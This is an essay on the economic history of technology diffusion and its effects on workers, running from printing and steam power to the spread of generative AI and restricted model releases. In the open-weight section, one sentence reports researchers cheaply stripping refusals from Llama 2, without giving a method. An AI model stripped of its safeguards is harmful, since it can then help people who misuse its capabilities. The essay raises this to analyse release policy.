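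Lawmakers in the American South tried to keep enslaved people from learning to read and write. South Carolina's assembly made it an offence in 1740 to teach an enslaved person to write. In 1829 David Walker, a free Black writer in Boston, published a call to resist slavery, which sailors carried to southern ports, and several states then tightened their laws. North Carolina's legislators declared in 1830 that teaching slaves to read and write "has a tendency to excite dissatisfaction in their minds". They set fines or prison for white teachers, allowed whipping for Black teachers, and banned giving enslaved people books or pamphlets. They exempted teaching "the use of figures", presumably because owners wanted workers who could count.

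Some enslaved people learned anyway, and historians estimate that about 5 to 10 percent did. In the 1870 census, after abolition, 80 percent of Black Americans aged fourteen and over could not write, compared with about 12 percent of white Americans. The figure for Black Americans fell to 45 percent in 1900 and 16 percent in 1930. Books were cheap throughout those sixty years, but southern states spent far less on Black schools than on white ones.

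### Towns with a press and towns without

Print also reached some places long before others. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Dittmar (2011) used this unevenness to estimate how a press affected a city's growth. In his data, about 200 of more than 1,000 historic cities had presses by 1500. Between 1500 and 1600, the cities with presses grew 60 percent faster than otherwise similar cities, though they had not grown faster before.

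Printers might have chosen towns that were about to do well, so Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked, to estimate the effect of printing on growth. Only a few men in Mainz knew how to cast movable type around 1450, and the earliest known published instructions date from 1540, so the craft spread outward with the people who had learned it. Towns near Mainz got presses earlier for reasons that had little to do with their prospects, and distance from Mainz did not predict growth before printing. When Dittmar compared cities using only the differences in adoption that distance explains, the effect remained very large.

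The benefits of printing stayed local because books were heavy, fragile and easily spoiled by damp. Carrying and insuring 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain, 280 kilometres away, cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Printers found it easier to reprint a text in another town than to send copies there. Merchants in printing towns could buy manuals on interest, currency conversion and bookkeeping. The advantage was largest in ports, where traders had the most use for these manuals.

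Thomas Platter, born in 1499, attended a school where nine teachers lectured in one room at the same hour. None of the teachers owned a printed book, and students copied down what they dictated. Platter began formal schooling at 18, later worked as a rope maker in Zurich to pay for books, taught himself Hebrew and Greek, and became a schoolmaster, professor and printer. Unlike him, most book buyers were merchants, lawyers, officials and other townspeople who already had some money.

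City size is an imperfect measure of prosperity. More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so cities grew by attracting migrants, and some of a printing town's growth came at the expense of other places. That would help explain why economists found no effect of print on whole countries' productivity. The method also assumes that nothing besides printing spread outward from the same part of Germany after 1500 and made cities grow. The Reformation is the obvious candidate for such an influence, and the press contributed to its success.

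### Machines arrive sooner, and poor countries use them less

A country can fall behind because a technology arrives late or because people make little use of it after it arrives. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri measured both for 25 technologies invented over the past two centuries, in 139 countries, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017).

They start from a regularity in the data. If you plot the number of telephone lines relative to a country's GDP over time, the curves for different countries have nearly the same shape, but some sit further to the right and some lower down. In simplified form, for country *c* in year *t*:

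log(use / GDP) = *a*_c + *f*(*t* − *D*_c)

The function *f* is the common shape of the curves. *D*_c, the *adoption lag*, is the number of years between the invention and its arrival in the country, and it moves the curve to the right. *a*_c, the *intensity of use*, moves the curve up or down. For example, a country with too few roads will have fewer trucks than its income would suggest, however early the first truck arrived. Expensive credit, taxes and interest groups that block a technology also lower the intensity of use.

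Suppose telephones reach a rich country in 1880 and a poor one, which produces a tenth as much per person, in 1920. The rich country eventually has 50 lines per 100 people. Comin and Mestieri assume that demand grows in proportion to income, so the poor country would eventually have 5 lines per 100 people if it used telephones as intensively for its income. They found that average intensity outside the West was 47 percent of the Western level, which would leave the poor country with about 2.4. This shortfall of 2.6 lines per 100 people would remain even after the poor country had made up for its 40-year delay.

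The average lag across all countries and technologies was 42 years, but it has shrunk over time, most of all in poor countries. Cotton spindles and steamships spread very slowly everywhere, and much more slowly outside the West, while mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within a few years (Comin 2016). But the gap between rich and poor countries in how much they use a technology is wider for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago.

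Comin and Mestieri then put both trends into a model of economic growth. Average income in the West was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. With their technology estimates alone, the model reproduces about three quarters of the increase. In their account, much of the divergence came from the late arrival of technologies in the nineteenth century and from less intensive use of them in the twentieth. The model does not explain why intensity diverged. It also treats technology as the cause of income. Comin and Mestieri correct for richer countries buying more of everything, but bad government or poor schooling could hold back both technology and income.

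### Where AI has arrived, and who uses it

AI has hardly any adoption lag by these standards. Within three years of ChatGPT's release, Misra, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft were measuring its use in 147 economies in *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025). They estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at least once during the period. The estimates come from anonymous data on Microsoft's platforms, adjusted to account for phones, other operating systems and people without internet access. Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

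Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) covers the period to March 2026. Two news reports carry the figures for the following quarter, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) in Chinese and one by the news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (InfoQuest, 2026) in Thai. Microsoft groups countries into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South:

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
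|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

A United Nations panel warned in July that uneven adoption could worsen global inequality, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026). The gap in AI use between the North and the South, in percentage points, has widened each time it has been measured. But the ratio between their rates of use has barely changed, and in the latest quarter use grew slightly faster in the South in proportional terms. When both groups start low and grow at similar rates, the gap in points widens at first. It would have to narrow later, as the gap in literacy did, if nearly everyone in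 the North came to use AI.

Differences between individual countries are much larger. In the second quarter of 2026, the United Arab Emirates led with 73.3 percent, while Thailand had 13.4 percent. The United States, home of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranked 21st with 33.0 percent.

Part of the gap in AI use comes from unequal internet access. Microsoft reports that 65.7 percent of people in the Global South are online, compared with 90.1 percent in the North. Dividing AI users by people online gives about 23 percent in the South and 31 percent in the North. If the same share of people were online in the South as in the North, and the newly connected used AI at the same rate as those already online, the share of people using AI in the South would rise from 15.4 to about 21 percent, closing a little under half of the gap. That estimate is generous, since people still offline tend to be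 poorer and less schooled than those online. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing needed to use AI.

Language accounts for some of the remaining gap. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text for models to learn from, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access. Models also split text in many of these languages into more tokens, so the same sentence can cost several times as much to process as in English. In 2023, Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that token counts for the same text differed by up to 15 times between languages, though newer models have reduced these differences.

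Better models can quickly narrow the gap between languages. On a standard knowledge test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, while GPT-4o scored 9 points lower. On a harder version, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese. AI use rose by 34 percent in Japan and 43 percent in South Korea between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Microsoft attributes much of the rise to the models' improvement in these languages, but new government policies and image generators arrived in the same period, and its data cannot separate their effects.

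Within countries, use now differs more by age and education than by sex. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and outside economists, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues inferred sex from users' first names. About 80 percent of early users had typically masculine names, but by June 2025 slightly more than half had feminine ones. Nearly half of the messages from adults came from people under 26. ChatGPT was also growing fastest in poorer countries, which is consistent with Microsoft's figures because one product can spread quickly from a very low base. Surveys still show a gap between the sexes. Nicholas Otis and colleagues reviewed 18 studies in 2024 and found women less likely than men to use generative AI in nearly every region and occupation.

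In the United States, the Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 58 percent of adults under 30 had tried ChatGPT, compared with 10 percent of those 65 and over. About half of college graduates had used it, compared with 18 percent of people with a high school education or less. The education gap matters because a chatbot can explain things in plain words to people who left school early, and they use it least.

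### A free chatbot and the strongest model

Microsoft's measure counts a student who asked one question in three months and a programmer who runs AI agents all day as one user each. Measuring intensity in Comin and Mestieri's sense requires data on how much people use a technology, which companies seldom publish. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has released shares of conversations by country. In its 2025 figures, the United States had the largest share of Claude use, at 21.6 percent, and India the second largest, at 5.8 percent.

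Dividing each country's share of Claude use by its share of world output gives a rough measure of intensity. The United States produces about 15 percent of world output and India about 8 percent, after adjusting for lower prices in India. Intensity is then 21.6 ÷ 15 = 1.44 for the United States and 5.8 ÷ 8 = 0.73 for India, so India uses Claude about half as intensively. That is close to the average of 47 percent for older technologies outside the West.

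The match is partly coincidence. At market exchange rates India produces less than 4 percent of world output, and by that measure it uses Claude more intensively than the United States. Economic historians prefer adjusted prices for comparing living standards, but AI companies charge by the token in dollars, and an Indian firm pays for them at the market rate. Claude is also only one AI product among many, and it is popular with programmers, in a country that exports a lot of software. Anthropic describes use in India as concentrated. India seems to have no measurable lag, but nobody can yet say how intensively it uses AI.

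Free chatbot users also typically get a smaller AI model than the best available, and a limit on messages. In Comin and Mestieri's model, a country's lag is the age of the best version of a technology it uses. By that measure, a free user is a year or so behind, which makes no difference if the task is rewriting a letter.

Long tasks can cost much more, because an AI agent may read and write a great deal before it finishes. At GPT-6 Astra's prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, a job that reads 5 million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $60. That is about a week's income for someone with the world's median income, though discounts for text the model reads more than once would lower the cost. The same job would cost 60 cents with OpenAI's small Luna model, but Luna might not be able to do it.

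Flat monthly plans used to hide such differences, but companies are moving heavy users off them. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Microsoft Copilot customers paying by use grew by more than 75 percent in the quarter to September 2026, and that spending on agent features at Microsoft's GitHub business more than doubled. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, calls this "business-funded demand". The heaviest users are therefore likely to be people whose employers pay. Companies do lower prices in poorer markets. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered Indian users a free year of its cheapest paid plan. But such plans seldom include unlimited use of the strongest model.

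### Restricted release

Some people who can pay still cannot get the strongest version of an AI model. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos is available only to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply and are approved.

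OpenAI tried an early form of staged release with GPT-2 in 2019. It held back the full model for fear of mass-produced fake text, released progressively larger versions over nine months, and then published the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 could write a plausible paragraph and little else, so its harmless record is a poor guide to the risks of releasing models that can find unknown flaws in software.

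Supporters of limits point out that such a model helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders need more time. Someone has to write the fix and thousands of organisations have to install it, while an attacker needs to find only one that has not. Giving defenders the model first lets them repair some flaws before others can use it to look for them. A company can also widen access later if its fears prove wrong, but it cannot undo an attack. Without a version for approved users, the safeguards would also block researchers who have good reasons to ask dangerous questions.

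Critics object that the company alone decides who counts as a defender. A large security firm or a university can easily show that it belongs on the list. A volunteer who maintains a free program that banks depend on may have no organisation to apply through, and a hospital in a poor country may not know it can apply. Approved firms also gain an advantage over competitors still waiting for approval. The public version may refuse to answer a nursing student's question about poisons because it resembles one a poisoner might ask.

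A head start of a few months helps a good deal if the early-access list includes the people who can repair the software. If the list is mainly large firms protecting their own systems, everyone else waits for access without getting the repairs. No patch exists for a new pathogen, so a head start helps less in biology, where the case for limits rests on how much harm a single misuse could do.

### What open-weight models change

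The makers of *open-weight* models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Users don't need an account, and the company cannot vet them, cut them off or raise the price. By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies and trailed the best closed models by some months.

People whom the large companies serve badly can adapt open models themselves. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has built models for Southeast Asian languages on top of open ones from Google and others. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends a similar approach for developing countries, which it says will gain more from cheap "small AI" designed for particular tasks and local languages than from building frontier models. A clinic can run a small model on a laptop even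 without an internet connection. The largest open models need servers with many expensive chips, so most people would rent them from a hosting company and pay by the token, as they do for closed models, but with more sellers to choose from.

The same freedom lets people remove safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove nearly all the refusals from the largest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 model. Once someone publishes a model that finds software flaws as well as Mythos does, anyone with the hardware to run it has that ability, whether or not they are on an approval list. Restricted release is then a short, deliberate adoption lag, and its length depends on how far open models trail behind. A few months may be enough to repair widely used programs, but many hospitals and small firms take longer to install an update.

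## What machine power did to workers

Few nineteenth-century workers bought a steam engine, but many worked beside one or lost work to one. Employers bought the engines, just as they probably now pay for the heaviest use of AI. The effect of cheap power on workers therefore depended on how many people employers still needed, for which tasks, and at what pay. The most detailed evidence on tasks comes from a US government survey in the 1890s, which nobody managed to analyse properly for more than a century.

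### Six hundred products, made by hand and by machine

In 1894 Congress asked Carroll Wright, the Commissioner of Labor, to find out how machinery was affecting labour and the cost of production. Legislators wanted the work done soon because the men who remembered the old methods were dying. Wright's agents visited large factories and copied figures from the books and payrolls. They then looked for people who still made the same products by hand, but found them for only about a quarter of the products. For the rest, they relied on old records and the memories of people who had once done the work. One case went back to 1813.

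*Hand and Machine Labor*, which Wright's department published in 1899, covers 672 products, 626 of them manufactured goods. For each product it lists every task in order, with the worker's job title, the tools, the source of power and the time. The tables fill most of its nearly 1,600 pages, and Wright admitted that his staff could not add them up. In *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, the economic historians Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) digitised the tables and found that making a product in a factory took, on average, 14 percent of the labour time it took in a workshop.

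That figure somewhat overstates the factories' advantage, because Wright told his agents to pick the most advanced factories and the most old-fashioned workshops they could find. The times also leave out the work of building the machines and mining the coal. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022), in *Mechanization Takes Command?*, compared the gap with the growth of American manufacturing. Output per worker would have had to grow by 1.8 percent a year throughout the century for the whole sector to improve that much, and their rough estimate of the actual rate is 1.5 percent.

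### A hundred pairs of shoes

For one of the products, a medium-grade men's laced shoe in calf leather, the agents compared a shoemaker who made a single pair to order with a factory that made 1,500 pairs, and scaled both sets of times to 100 pairs.

The shoemaker's work consisted of 72 tasks. He traced the customer's foot and carved a wooden last, the form on which he built the shoe. The carving took 54 minutes a pair, or about 90 hours for a hundred customers. Instead of tracing feet and carving lasts, the factory bought lasts in standard sizes from a firm that turned them on a lathe, and used them for thousands of pairs. The factory avoided those 90 hours partly because customers accepted standard sizes. Wright's staff still judged most factory goods to be as good as the handmade version or better.

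The factory had 173 tasks, and 80 of them used steam-powered machines. Workers still cut out many of the parts with knives and scissors. Choosing the leather had been one task for the shoemaker, who cut a pair from a single hide. In the factory it became eight, because the parts came from different hides and workers had to match them by look and feel. Other tasks merged, as when a heavy sewing machine locked the shank in place and attached the outsole in one step, which the shoemaker had done with two kinds of awl. Some factory tasks had no equivalent in the workshop, such as firing the steam engine, stamping the maker's name and size, and boxing shoes for shipment.

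Across all manufactured goods, a third of the factory tasks were new in this sense, while only 4 percent of the hand tasks had disappeared. The work of engineers and firemen, who tended the steam engines, made up about 15 percent of the new tasks, and supervising, inspecting and packing made up roughly another 20 percent. Because no factory worker was responsible for the whole shoe, as a shoemaker had been, the owner had to pay people to check the work.

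These figures support the idea that machines create tasks as well as eliminate them, but the new tasks took little time. For a product that took 100 hours by hand, the factory needed about 14 hours. New tasks took up roughly 2 of those, far fewer than the 86 hours saved. A trade that saved this much labour could keep all its workers only by selling about seven times as much. American manufacturers as a group managed more than that. Atack and colleagues conclude that output grew so much that manufacturing employed far more people at the end of the process, both in number and as a share of all workers. Railways and canals helped by bringing distant customers within reach.

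### How much of the saving came from the engine

Steam engines seem to explain only part of the saving. Just 55 percent of the factory operations that Wright's staff matched to a hand operation used steam or water power. The rest were still manual work, and they too had become much faster.

In the 2022 article, Atack and colleagues compared powered and unpowered factory operations within the same product. Powered operations took about 65 percent less time than unpowered ones. Their averages imply that an unpowered factory operation took about 30 percent of the time it took by hand, and a powered one about 11 percent. By this estimate, power accounts for a third of the total time saved.

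That may overstate the effect of power, because owners presumably bought machines for the jobs in which they expected to save the most time. To correct for this, the researchers listed the verbs in the descriptions of the hand tasks, such as cutting, sewing, marking and overseeing. They gave only this list to a colleague who knew the history of technology, and asked which actions a machine could have performed by 1900. They then used only the differences in power use that the colleague's answers predicted. The share of the time saving that power explains dropped to just under a quarter.

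Much of the rest came from how owners organised the work. In a typical workshop one person did several tasks, while in a factory most people did one task repeatedly. This division of labour accounts for about 16 percent of the saving. American factories later had a similar experience with electric motors, which brought most of their gains after managers rearranged the machines.

### The loss of skill

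Andrew Ure, an admirer of factories, predicted in 1835 that "mere overlookers of machines" would replace skilled craftsmen. Historians call this *deskilling*, and they can use Wright's tables to test who or what caused it. In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode sorted 1,703 job titles into white-collar staff, skilled craftsmen, semi-skilled operatives and common labourers, then looked at which group had done each operation by hand and which did it in the factory.

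Skilled workers did 44 percent of the operations in hand production but 13 percent of the same operations in factories. Their share also fell in operations that used no power, from 42 percent to 17.5 percent. Powered machinery accounts for only 7 percent of the deskilling in a simple comparison and 16 percent with the corrected method.

Division of labour mattered far more than machine power. The average hand worker performed nearly half of the operations that went into a product, while the average factory worker performed 9 percent. An owner who gives each worker a single operation doesn't need anyone who knows the whole craft, whether or not the factory has an engine.

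| Difference between workshop and factory | Share of the time saved | Share of the deskilling |
|---|---|---|
| Powered machinery | 24 to 33% | 7 to 16% |
| Finer division of labour | about 16% | about 46% |
| Larger production runs | about 2% | about 17% |
| Older date of the hand record | about 10% | about 11% |

Only the figures for powered machinery come from a method designed to isolate cause and effect. The others come from looser comparisons of similar products, so a factory that divided its work finely may also have differed in ways nobody recorded.

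The measure of skill is also rough, because it depends on job titles. A shoemaker counts as skilled and a man at a trimming machine as semi-skilled. Yet Josephine Goldmark, who studied factory fatigue, wrote in 1912 that the trimmer had to turn each unfinished shoe rapidly against a spinning blade, and that a small slip would cut into the upper. The comparison also leaves out tasks that existed only in factories, and some of these, such as running the engine or supervising a room, took skill. Census records for manufacturing as a whole show a smaller change. Between 1850 and 1910, the share of skilled manual workers fell by 17 percentage points and the share of operatives and labourers rose by 7. Most of the other 10 points went to office staff.

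The change had advantages for young people choosing a trade. A boy in 1820 who wanted to make shoes had to learn the whole craft and how to run a small business, while one in 1895 could quickly learn a single operation on the job. Such factory work paid fairly well for much of the twentieth century. Craftsmen who had already learned a whole trade lost the most. Blacksmiths, for example, could not compete with factories that made rakes and ploughs, and either turned to repairs or disappeared. Nobody can trace individual craftsmen through Wright's survey, because he left out the workers' names and the government later destroyed the forms.

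### Steam and skill in England

England industrialised earlier, and steam seems to have reduced the share of unskilled men there. De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf (2020), in *Human Capital Formation During the First Industrial Revolution*, counted the 2,207 steam engines installed in England by 1800 and used parish baptism registers from 1813 to 1820 to grade the occupations of more than 2.6 million men by skill. Counties with more engines per person had fewer unskilled men and more engineers, wrights and machine makers.

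Counties with more skilled workers may have bought more engines. To allow for this, de Pleijt and colleagues used the share of each county's rock that dates from the Carboniferous period, when most English coal formed. Coal made engines cheap to run, and the skills of local people could not have affected where rock formed 300 million years ago. They estimated that going from no engines to the number in the West Riding of Yorkshire, an early industrial centre, lowered the share of unskilled men by 13 percentage points, from an average of 42 percent.

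Steam had the opposite effect on schooling. Even as books were getting cheaper, the same increase in engines cut the number of primary schools per person by 64 percent compared with the average county. It also widened the gap in literacy between men and women by 11 points, mainly because fewer women learned to read and write. Lancashire had 265 engines, while its rural neighbour Westmorland had no engines but five times as many schools per person.

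The English and American results conflict less than they seem to, because they compare factory work with different jobs. De Pleijt and colleagues think that most of the new English factory hands had been farm labourers, for whom tending a machine was a step up. The same job would have been a step down for an American shoemaker. The two studies also classify skill differently. In the English county figures, a man who worked a simple machine could count as more than unskilled, while the American study counts his job as a loss of skill if a craftsman had done it before.

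The baptism registers recorded only fathers' occupations, so the English gain in skill was measured only among men, although women and children did most of the work in early cotton mills. The demand for child labour may also help explain why the schools closed or never opened.

### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Farm labourers who did not move to factories were in a weaker position. In winter, many in England relied for up to half of their income on threshing, which meant beating the grain out of the harvested crop with a flail. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought more of them after 1810 as the machines became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much, and a water-powered one about ten times as much.

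In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to attack threshing machines. Over the next two years more than 3,000 riots followed across 45 counties, with arson, looting and threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put down the revolt, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) asked whether threshing machines had caused the riots, because 1830 also brought bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. They located the machines using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and government surveys of farming. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a known machine and 13.6 percent of those without one. Winter unemployment was also higher in parishes with machines, at 7.6 percent compared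 with 5.5 percent, but summer unemployment was not.

A simple comparison of parishes could understate how many riots the machines caused, because farmers who expected trouble might have avoided buying one. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate the effect. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and the soil influenced how much wheat a parish grew. Parishes with more heavy clay had fewer machines and fewer riots. This method gives an estimate of about 6.4 extra riots for each recorded machine, while the simple comparison gives 0.39.

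The larger number is probably too high, though the direction of the effect is more believable. The sources record only about 600 machines in all of England and Wales before 1830, and rioters attacked nearly that many in half a year. Each machine in the data probably represents several that nobody advertised, which inflates the estimated effect of a single machine.

Riots were less common near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. The machines provoked more riots where landowners had enclosed the common land, since families there had lost the grazing and fuel that might have helped them through a winter without wages. A discussion-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* also reported that farmers in the riot areas were slower to adopt new technology for decades afterwards. This finding is less secure because the abstract of the published article does not repeat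 it.

Handloom weavers suffered a longer decline, after a boom that machines had created. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap, so merchants needed more weavers to turn it into cloth. In the terms used for AI, the spinning machine complemented weavers, and their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. The power loom was a substitute for them, and by 1830 their pay was back to 75 pence. The number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, even though pay had begun to fall long before then, and dropped to 43,000 by 1850.

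### Engels' pause

Weavers and threshers were in unlucky trades, so their losses are weak evidence of how the average worker fared. Friedrich Engels thought that British industrialists in general were getting rich at the expense of their workers. The economic historian Robert Allen called the decades in which this seemed to be true "Engels' pause". According to his 2009 paper of that name, real wages (wages adjusted for prices) stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew and the rate of profit doubled. After the middle of the century, wages began to rise in line with output.

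The most commonly quoted figures from Allen's work cover 1780 to 1840, when output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by 12 percent. His earlier paper, *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income*, put the rise in output per worker at 37 percent between 1800 and 1840. Carl Benedikt Frey's book *The Technology Trap* (2019) used the 46 and 12 percent figures to warn that workers might wait a long time for the benefits of AI.

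In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) disputes both numbers. He calculates that Allen's own method gives output growth of 39 percent, not 46. The 12 percent figure for real wages comes from an older price index, and Allen's preferred index gives 18 percent. These revisions narrow the gap between output and wage growth from 34 percentage points to 21.

Crafts's larger objection is about who got the money. To work out labour's share of national income, he divides what employers paid a worker by what the worker produced:

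labour's share = (*w* / *p*) ÷ (*Y* / *L*)

Here *w* is the money wage, *Y*/*L* is output per worker, and *p* is a price index. Allen used the prices of what workers bought because no good yearly index for the whole economy existed. Crafts says *p* should cover the prices of everything the country produced. The two indices diverged because exports such as cotton cloth became much cheaper. If the price of cloth halves and a mill worker's wage stays the same, the worker can buy no more bread than before, but the mill owner must sell twice as much cloth to pay the wage.

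Estimates of labour's share depend heavily on the price index used to adjust wages. Crafts starts from a share of 55.8 percent in 1800. By 1840 output per worker had risen by 26 percent. Wages had risen by 34 percent measured against the prices of British output, which raises labour's share to 55.8 × 1.34 ÷ 1.26, or about 59 percent. Measured against the cost of living, wages had risen by only 16 percent, and the same formula gives about 51 percent, close to Allen's figure for that year.

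| Year | Labour, Allen | Labour, Crafts | Profits, Allen | Profits, Crafts | Land rents, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5% | 61.0% | 21.8% | 17.2% | about 22% |
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 25.9% | 25.9% | 18.3% |
| 1840 | 49.0% | 59.2% | 38.5% | 28.3% | 12.5% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% | 47.1% | 31.3% | 8.5% |

In Crafts's figures, the share of income going to profits rose by 14 percentage points between 1770 and 1860 and the share going to land rents fell by 13, while labour's share hardly changed. Mill owners therefore gained relative to landowners. Labour's share fell in the late eighteenth century, before steam had much effect, but recovered by the 1830s.

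Crafts's shares are not precise either. Profits are what is left after wages and rents, so any error in those also affects profits. His labour share also jumps to 65 percent in 1850 and falls back to 60 percent ten years later, which looks like noise in the data. But Allen's own later estimates, based on contemporary tables of social classes, support him, putting labour's share at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846.

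### Forty years of waiting

Allen and Crafts give nearly the same account of real wages, because Crafts uses Allen's series. Average real earnings rose by only about 5 percent between 1790 and 1830, then by 35 percent over the next thirty years. Somebody who started work at fifteen in 1790 would have been fifty-five before wages clearly began to climb. Some historians think the wait was shorter. Gregory Clark estimated that real earnings rose by 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimated 35 percent, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their figures. The wait could instead have been longer, because some of the small gain in earnings may have come from extra work. Voth concluded from the testimony of court witnesses that Londoners worked considerably longer hours by 1800 than in the 1750s.

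A rise of 5 percent in forty years may still have been better than what workers would have had without the new industries. Britain's population grew by about 1.1 percent a year between 1770 and 1820, up from less than 0.4 percent in the previous seventy years. Estimates suggest that wages in the earlier economy held steady only if the population grew by less than 0.5 percent a year. From this, Crafts calculates that population growth alone would have cut real wages by about a quarter between 1770 and 1820, but they rose by 12 percent. The calculation assumes that the population would have grown as much without the new industries. Historians have linked much of the growth to earlier marriage, which regular wages may have encouraged, so industry may have caused part of the pressure on wages that it relieved.

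Allen attributes the later rise in wages to investment. In his model, new machinery raised the demand for capital, and therefore profits. Owners reinvested those profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for the technology in use. Wages then rose in line with output. On this view, inequality was part of the process that eventually raised wages. That conclusion depends partly on the model's assumption that savings came from property owners. If workers had earned more and saved some of it, or if the government had taxed profits to build schools and railways, the same investment might have happened with a shorter wait for higher wages.

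Crafts argues that wages grew slowly because the whole economy did. Steam added almost nothing to productivity before 1830, and textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13 percent of British workers even in 1851. Output per worker grew by 0.3 percent a year between 1800 and 1830, then by 0.9 percent a year until 1860, and wage growth sped up with it. Jeffrey Williamson had partly blamed the slow start on the wars with France from 1793 to 1815, when the government borrowed money that might otherwise have gone into building factories.

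In *Learning by Doing* (2015), James Bessen uses American textile mills to explain why weavers' pay took decades to rise. Weavers on power looms needed skills they could learn only at the machine. At first those skills were of little use elsewhere, so threatening to leave gave weavers little bargaining power. Pay rose once many mills used similar looms and competed for experienced workers. Other historians put more weight on factory laws, unions and the spread of the vote, which gave workers ways to claim a larger share of what they produced.

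New occupations also drew people into better-paid work. Allen counted 253,000 British families in the lower middle class (clerks, shopkeepers and others above manual work) in 1798 and 649,000 in 1846, an increase from 8.6 to 15.4 percent of all families. The tables do not show which class those families had belonged to a generation earlier. Between 1820 and 1850, average real earnings rose by a third, while four out of five handloom weaving jobs disappeared. Some weavers' children may have become clerks, but a fifty-year-old weaver had little chance of doing so.

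## What the spread of reading and writing did to scribes and clerks

The skill of writing belonged to the worker, whereas a factory owner could buy a machine and set almost anyone to work at it. An employer who wanted letters written had to hire someone who could write, and that person could leave and write letters for somebody else. While few people could write, those who could were able to charge well for it.

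Reading and writing have more uses as more people learn them, since a letter needs a reader as well as a writer. The British Post Office carried about 76 million letters in 1839 and nearly 350 million in 1850. Most of the growth came from the penny post, which began in 1840, but a cheap stamp was little use to a family in which nobody could read the reply. The extra pay for being able to write shrinks as more people learn. Once nearly every applicant can write, an employer has no reason to pay more for one who can, though the skill can still be worth a great deal to the people who have it.

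### Copyists after Gutenberg

Manuscript copyists sold writing more directly than anyone, and printers took over much of their work within a generation. According to History of Information's *Printer in 1568 ce*, printers produced about 325 to 350 surviving editions from the early 1450s to the end of 1469. They produced more than 400 in 1470 and 1471 and nearly 800 in 1472 and 1473, and the output of handwritten books fell in the same decade.

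On 12 May 1472, scribes and illuminators in Genoa asked the city council to restrain "strangers who print volumes". They wanted to stop German printers from making breviaries, missals, books of hours and grammars, the specialities of Bartolomeo Lupoto's workshop. History of Information's *Scribes in Genoa Attempt to Block Competition from Printers* also reports that Lupoto, who had sold only manuscripts, went on to sell printed books with hand decoration. He had a shop and customers, and his illuminators could still paint printed pages, whereas a plain copyist had only handwriting to sell.

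Other authorities sided with the printers. In 1469 the councillors of Venice granted Johannes of Speyer, the city's first printer, a five-year monopoly and said printing should be expanded, according to Primary Sources on Copyright. He died the next year, the monopoly lapsed and competitors moved in. In France, two scholars at the Sorbonne brought a press to Paris in 1470, when printers had barely begun to work outside Mainz by 1460. These dates make it hard to believe a story repeated in Joel Mokyr's *The Lever of Riches* (1990), that the scribes' guild of Paris kept the press out for twenty years.

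Some copyists moved into printing. Peter Schöffer was copying manuscripts in Paris in 1449, then worked with Gutenberg and became a partner in one of the first printing firms. The move was risky. Of about 100 printing houses that had worked in Venice by 1490, only 23 were active in the following decade, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing*. Other copyists may have turned to legal and notarial writing, which a press could not easily take over because each contract was different. But a notary needed legal training and an official appointment, so only some copyists could become notaries. Ludovico Arrighi, a scribe in the papal chancery, found another use for his skill in 1522, when he published a printed manual that taught the chancery's handwriting.

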